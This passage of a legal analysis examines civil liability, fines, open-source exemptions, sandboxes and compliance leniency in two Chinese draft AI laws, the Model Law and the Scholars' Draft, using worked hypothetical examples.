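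A developer that fails to cut off a serious violator does not automatically share the violator's liability. The victim would have to claim under Article 66, and the developer could still avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault. The drafters did not specify who decides whether a violation is serious. If a developer acts too early, the customer it cut off could sue for breach of contract.

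### Defective products

When a defect in an AI product causes harm, Article 88 of the Scholars' Draft lets the victim claim compensation from the producer and seller, as the Civil Code already does. It also lets an AI provider or user that has compensated the victim recover the money from the producer and seller.

Suppose a delivery robot with a faulty sensor knocks down a pedestrian, and the courier firm using it pays RMB 80,000 because it had skipped a safety check. Article 88 gives the firm a claim against the manufacturer, but does not specify whether the firm can recover the whole sum or only the part due to the sensor. Full recovery would mean the firm paid nothing for its own carelessness, so a court would probably award less.

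If the provider or user is also the producer and seller, the victim may choose between suing under the AI law and suing for product liability. Product liability is better for the victim if the company can show that it was careful but the victim can prove a defect. For critical AI, the AI law is better if the victim cannot identify a defect, because the company would have to disprove fault.

The draft does not define "producer", so it is unclear whether a laboratory that trained the robot's model would count as one. Lin includes defects in AI software under the manufacturer's no-fault liability and gives the failure of an autonomous driving system as an example. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, treated a chatbot as a service.

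### Damages, insurance and public interest suits

The second paragraph of the Model Law's Article 66 bases compensation either on the losses of users and other affected people or organisations, or on what the developer or provider gained. If a company earned RMB 200,000 from an app that clones an actor's voice, and the actor could prove only RMB 50,000 in lost work, compensation could be based on either amount. The article does not specify who chooses. If both the losses and the gains are hard to determine, the court sets a sum according to the circumstances.

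In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025), Xu Wei expects courts to set most awards against generative AI providers at their discretion or within statutory amounts, because losses and gains are hard to calculate. Xu favors low awards, since providers are usually only negligent and an answer in one conversation often reaches few people. Xu would also exclude downstream harm. For instance, if a chatbot falsely accused someone of a crime and a user repeated the story, the provider would not have to compensate that person for losing their job as a result.

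Article 89 of the Scholars' Draft lets victims claim punitive damages, which go beyond their actual loss, if the wrongdoer knew of significant safety risks in an AI product or service and did not take the necessary measures, and the circumstances are serious. Article 1207 of the Civil Code is narrower because it covers only defective products and requires death or serious damage to health. Article 89 sets no multiplier or ceiling, so the judge would decide the amount.

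Article 91 lets victims claim directly from the insurer of an AI provider or user, and the wrongdoer pays any shortfall. If the video service owed RMB 30,000 and its policy covered RMB 20,000, the insurer would pay RMB 20,000 and the service RMB 10,000. But the draft does not make insurance compulsory. Article 26 encourages developers and providers to buy it, while Article 91 covers only providers' and users' policies, so it gives victims no direct claim on a developer's policy.

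When a violation affects many people, each may lose too little to make suing worthwhile. Article 67 of the Model Law and Article 92 of the Scholars' Draft let public prosecutors, consumer organisations and other bodies chosen by the AI authorities sue on behalf of the public when someone provides AI in violation of the law and infringes the rights of many individuals. Both articles cover only the provision of AI, so these bodies could not use them against a laboratory that only trains models or a business that misuses one. The articles also do not specify whether a successful suit would compensate the victims or only stop the unlawful conduct.

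## Exemptions, fines and reduced penalties

Both drafts spare some people and companies from legal consequences, but this does not always reduce the compensation victims can claim. If an activity falls outside the AI law, the victim has to rely on the Civil Code. If a statute limits compensation, the victim may recover less than they lost. If a regulator waives a fine or a prosecutor drops a case, the victim's claim for compensation stays the same.

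### Activities outside the Scholars' Draft

Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft excludes a person's use of AI for personal or family affairs, scientific research on AI, and free and open-source AI. It leaves military AI to separate rules from the Central Military Commission. Version 1.0 of the Model Law has no comparable exclusions.

In the essays by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law, a member of the drafting group, explains the exclusion for research. Han fears that university laboratories would otherwise have to assess risks and check data quality as companies do, which would hold back research. The exclusion would end once the work produced a product or service for other people. It is less clear whether it would cover a university testing an experimental fall alarm in volunteers' homes.

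Han argues that the law should focus on relationships where one side has much greater digital power and leave personal and family matters to the Civil Code. Suppose a man follows a chatbot's advice on pruning a tree, and a falling branch causes RMB 10,000 of damage to a neighbour's greenhouse. The neighbour could not use Article 86 against him but could sue him for negligence under the Civil Code. The result would be much the same, because both rules require fault. The personal-use exclusion covers only the man's use of the chatbot, so its provider would still have to comply with the AI law.

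Han would exclude free and open-source AI because those who publish a model have little control over how others use it, and because extra duties would damage an important part of the industry. Just Security's *Open Questions for China’s Open-Source AI Regulation* treats the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, as an example of a comprehensive national open-source strategy.

This exclusion is worse for victims than the one for personal use. They could still sue under the Civil Code, since Article 95 only provides that "this Law" does not apply. But they would normally have to prove fault, even if the model was large enough to count as critical AI, for which Article 85 presumes fault. A company could therefore avoid both the presumption and the yearly risk assessments by giving away its largest model.

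The wording may also exclude too much. Han describes an exemption for people who provide open-source AI free of charge, but Article 95 excludes the AI itself from the law. A clinic that runs a free diagnostic model on its own computers could argue that the law doesn't cover its use of the model.

### Two exemptions for open-source models

Article 90 separately spares open-source foundation models from joint liability for what others do with them. Article 95 already places free and open-source AI outside the law, so Article 90 may be meant for open-source models that are not free. For example, a company that publishes its model but charges businesses for a licence would still have to assess risks, but Article 90 would spare it from sharing liability if a customer used the model for fraud.

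Read literally, Articles 90 and 95 can treat a free model worse than a paid one. Suppose volunteers publish a free voice-cloning model and keep distributing it after learning that fraudsters use it. Article 95 puts the model outside the whole law, including the exemption in Article 90. The fraud victims could sue under Article 1169 of the Civil Code, which makes anyone who helps another person commit a tort jointly and severally liable. A company that charged for its open-source model could cite Article 90 in defense against the same claim. A court would probably try to avoid this result, but the draft does not address it.

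Zhang and colleagues also left "open source" undefined. Some developers publish a model's parameters but not its training data or code, and some licences prohibit certain uses. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, according to *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026). It exempts some systems released under free and open-source licences without defining them precisely, which Kazeeva thinks encourages companies to build "openish" systems.

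Wu, who otherwise defends fault liability, would exempt only AI that is both non-commercial and fully open-source, a narrower group than Article 95 exempts. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service might qualify under Article 95 because the model is free, but it would struggle to call the release non-commercial. But Wu's exemption would give those who qualify more protection, because it exempts them from liability and not just from the AI law. Wu accepts that open-sourcing may increase misuse and malicious exploitation, but would allow the exemption to encourage open-source development. Some victims could then go uncompensated, because they may be unable to find the person who misused the model.

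Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that liability should not depend on openness. Choi traces special treatment for open source to charitable immunity, a discredited theory that shielded charities from claims by people they had harmed. Under ordinary tort principles, a generous purpose does not excuse someone from liability for harm.

Article 1217 of China's Civil Code reduces a driver's liability to a passenger riding for free, unless the driver acted intentionally or with gross negligence. It does not reduce the driver's liability to an injured pedestrian. By analogy, someone who downloads a free model might reasonably receive less compensation if it harms them, but a stranger harmed by the model should not.

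The CASS-led group moved towards conditional relief after version 1.0. In the drafters' essays, Zhou Hui writes that version 2.0 would reduce or remove liability for providers of free, open-source AI under certain conditions, which Zhou does not list. In their published summary of version 3.0, Zhou and colleagues mention open-source governance and incentives but do not say whether this relief remains. The updated proposal that MLex reported on in April 2025 would clarify when developers may use copyrighted material to train open-source foundation models, which is a separate matter from liability for harm.

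### Compensation limits

The second paragraph of Article 85, on critical AI, applies any limit on compensation set by another law. The draft sets no limit itself. The provider cannot rely on the limit if "the developer or provider" acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

If a later statute limited compensation for failed medical AI to RMB 500,000 per person and a patient lost RMB 800,000, a provider that could not disprove fault would pay RMB 500,000. To recover the other RMB 300,000, the patient would probably have to prove intent or gross negligence, and would again face the difficulty of getting evidence from the company. Read literally, the wording could also make a careful provider lose the limit because the laboratory that developed its model was grossly negligent.

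Zhang and colleagues seem to have taken this limit on compensation from Article 1244 of the Civil Code, which covers highly dangerous activities. There, the limit makes up for the strictness of no-fault liability. It is harder to justify in Article 85, because a provider of critical AI can already avoid paying by proving that it was not at fault. Version 1.0 of the Model Law does not mention compensation limits.

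### Supervised trials

Both drafts provide for trials, often called regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under official supervision. Article 56 of the Model Law requires the regulator to issue rules on who may take part, how the trials work and how participants' duties and liability may be reduced. Article 66 of the Scholars' Draft offers developers and providers easier procedures, incentives or "liability relief". In *Experimentalist Governance*, Xu Lei also wants liability exemptions as part of an experimental approach to AI, along with risk management and the protection of rights.

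Neither article specifies whether the relief covers compensation. If a delivery robot injured a pedestrian during a test, the company might argue that "liability" includes civil liability. A court would probably reject this argument, because the regulator can waive its own fines, but the claim for compensation belongs to the pedestrian, who never agreed to take part in the test. China's Legislation Law also allows only statutes to set the basic rules of civil law, and Article 66 allows relief only "in accordance with law". The company's argument is slightly stronger under Article 56, which expressly requires the regulator to write rules on reducing liability.

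The EU's AI Act says that companies in its sandboxes remain liable for harm to third parties, but avoid administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Both Chinese drafts are unclear on this, and a similar sentence would fix that.

### Fines

Article 61 of the Model Law and Article 82 of the Scholars' Draft set the general rules on fines. Under both, the authorities first issue a warning, confiscate illegal income and order the company to correct the violation. A company that refuses to correct it faces a fine of up to RMB 1 million. In serious cases, the maximum is RMB 50 million or, as a share of the previous year's turnover, 4% in the Model Law and 5% in the Scholars' Draft.

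Neither text specifies whether the fixed sum or the percentage governs. The table shows the maximum fine on each reading.

| Previous year's turnover | Reading | Model Law | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB 500 million | Higher ceiling governs | RMB 50 million | RMB 50 million |
| RMB 500 million | Lower ceiling governs | RMB 20 million | RMB 25 million |
| RMB 2 billion | Higher ceiling governs | RMB 80 million | RMB 100 million |
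| RMB 2 billion | Lower ceiling governs | RMB 50 million | RMB 50 million |

The higher ceiling is more likely. The Personal Information Protection Law has the same formula as the Scholars' Draft, and in 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi RMB 8.026 billion under that law and others, far more than RMB 50 million. On this reading, the difference between 4% and 5% matters only for companies with a turnover above RMB 1 billion.

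Managers and other staff directly responsible also face fines of RMB 10,000 to RMB 100,000, or RMB 100,000 to RMB 1 million in serious cases. The Scholars' Draft adds a possible temporary ban from senior posts. Its fines also cover users, whereas Article 61 covers only developers and providers.

Article 61 applies to violations of Articles 34 to 51, so it leaves out the broad safety duty in Article 33. A company that breached only Article 33 might have to compensate a victim but would not be fined under Article 61.

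Article 63 of the Model Law sets a separate fine of up to 4% of turnover for developing or providing AI on the Negative List without a permit. It cites Article 32, which only lets people ask the regulator for clarification, instead of Article 24, which contains the ban on working without a permit. The Chinese text that DigiChina published has the same error. It also has a second error in Article 64, where a paragraph missing from the translation cites Article 42 for a filing rule that is in Article 49. The drafters probably renumbered the articles without updating the references.

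A regulator would no doubt read Article 63 as referring to Article 24, since it describes the forbidden conduct, but a company could contest a fine based on the wrong article. A bigger problem is that Article 63 caps the fine at a percentage of the previous year's turnover, with no fixed sum as an alternative. A start-up with no turnover that year could train a listed model without a permit and face a maximum fine of zero, although the regulator could still order it to stop.

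Fines go to the state. Under Article 187 of the Civil Code, a company that cannot pay everything it owes for the same conduct must compensate victims first. If it had RMB 20 million and owed victims RMB 15 million, only RMB 5 million would remain for a fine.

### Leniency for companies with compliance systems

Under both drafts, regulators would consider a company's conduct when setting a fine, including what it did to limit the harm. They could also be much more lenient with a company that has a working compliance system, meaning internal rules, checks and staff that help it follow the law.

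Article 55 of the Model Law has the regulator list minor violations that it will not punish. Under Article 69, if a developer or provider has broken the law but an evaluation finds its compliance system effective, the authorities treat the violation as minor and do not punish it. The article does not exclude serious violations, so a company could escape a fine of RMB 50 million. In criminal cases, prosecutors may decide not to prosecute or may recommend a lighter sentence. Article 69 relies here on a pilot scheme for corporate compliance that prosecutors began in 2020.

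Under Article 93 of the Scholars' Draft, a company can have an administrative penalty reduced or waived only if it has an effective system, cooperates with the investigation, corrects its conduct and accepts the penalty. Even then, the authorities may refuse. Users can qualify for this relief, but only developers and providers can qualify for leniency in criminal cases, and they must admit guilt.

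Zhang Linghan argues in the drafters' essays that the law should consider companies' compliance burdens and leave some room for mistakes, so that the industry can innovate. Wang, Zhu and colleagues similarly argue in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that the Model Law's exemptions let developers innovate without a disproportionate fear of punishment. Several of them helped write version 3.0. Leniency could also benefit the public if it gives companies a reason to find and fix problems early.

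Companies could earn leniency through paperwork alone. A provider might have complete risk assessments, training records and signed policies while its engineers ignore warnings about a dangerous fault. To prevent this, both drafts require the compliance system to be effective, but neither specifies who would judge that or by what standard. They also don't specify whether the system must have existed before the violation. If a company can set one up afterwards, it has less reason to spend money on compliance before anyone is hurt.

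Large companies would probably benefit most, because they can afford compliance departments. Cheng Ying of the Scholars' Draft group warns in the same essays that identical rules for all companies can give large ones a competitive advantage, and suggests lighter duties for small firms.

None of these articles cancels the duty to compensate victims. If the fall-alarm company escaped a fine because of its compliance system, it could still owe the injured man RMB 300,000. Its compliance records might help it show that it was not at fault. But if it accepted a penalty and corrected its conduct to get leniency under Article 93, he could use that as evidence that it breached its duties.
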